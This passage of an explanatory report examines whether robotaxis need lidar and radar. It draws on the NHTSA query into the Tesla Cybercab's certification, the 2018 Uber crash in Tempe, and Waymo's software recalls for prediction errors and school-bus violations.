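Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining how Tesla certified that a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors meets all applicable federal safety standards, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car. The query doesn't concern the choice of sensors.

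Self-certification is the standard US procedure, although the Cybercab is an unusual car to self-certify. Zoox instead requested an exemption for its robotaxi, and NHTSA approved a limited commercial service in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. NHTSA is also proposing to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves, which could settle part of the dispute.

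NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, with answers due by 30 October. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) says about 1,000 Cybercabs are in service. That figure appears to be NHTSA's estimate of how many vehicles the query covers, since the agency describes the initial deployment as "a small number".

### Why the records can't isolate the sensors

Even with complete data, comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates wouldn't show how much lidar and radar improve safety. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, so it has had years to correct its software. The companies also differ in their maps, cities and use of remote operators. Any of these differences could change the crash rate as much as a missing type of sensor.

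A fairer test would change only the sensors. Waymo could replay its recorded drives without the lidar and radar data and count the hazards that the cameras alone would miss. It would have to retrain the software first, because networks that combine camera and lidar data can fail without lidar even when the cameras work. Researchers could also compare Waymo's two hardware generations, but the company's public data break down mileage by location, not by hardware.

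Comparing fleets with similar sensors could show how much safety depends on things other than sensors. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo whose cars also had cameras, lidar and radar. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate whether its cars crashed more often than Waymo's. Waymo's record is strong evidence that a driverless car with these three types of sensor can have far fewer injury crashes than people do, but it doesn't show that the car needs all three.

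### When the sensors had already detected the hazard

Investigations of individual crashes can distinguish sensing failures from software failures more clearly. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar, cameras and a safety driver. The NTSB found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 m away, so steady braking at 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

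The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognise that she was crossing the road. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking to limit false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

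Another sensor would probably have changed little, because the car had already detected Herzberg several times. A second system that could brake independently might have saved her. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), but Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving. Uber's reasons were that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo, which had an interest in the result, simulated the crash with its AEB switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

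Waymo's first recall followed an error in predicting movement. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software that both cars ran misjudged where the pickup would go. Waymo updated the software in 444 cars. Another sensor would have confirmed the pickup's position but would not have corrected the prediction.

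In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's software estimates how much damage hitting each object would do, and it had given the pole a low score. The base of the pole was also level with the roadway, and the car's map showed no hard edge between them. Waymo corrected both problems in a recall of 672 cars. A second lidar would only have measured the same pole, and radar would have been a poor backup because wood reflects radio waves much more weakly than metal.

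Better sensing might have helped more in another group of Waymo crashes. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in 1,212 cars after low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. A thin chain returns few lidar points, so a higher-resolution lidar or camera could give the software more data for detecting it. But Waymo fixed the problem with a software update and didn't add a sensor.

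Waymo's school-bus cases mostly concern traffic rules. In September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district then reported 19 illegal passes that school year, several of them after Waymo had changed its software. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars.

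Radar can't detect a school bus's flashing lights, and lidar can at best measure the shape of its stop arm, so driverless cars depend on their cameras to recognise the signal. Waymo said that in Atlanta the lights and stop arm were out of the car's view. If so, another sensor on the same car wouldn't have detected them either. A radio message from the bus could have helped, and so could a rule that the car must wait whenever it can't tell whether a stopped school bus is loading.

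On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition that makes a similar allegation against Tesla, that its robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petition includes three links to video footage. If the allegation is correct, lidar and radar would probably not help, because a car learns the limit from signs, flashing lamps and maps.
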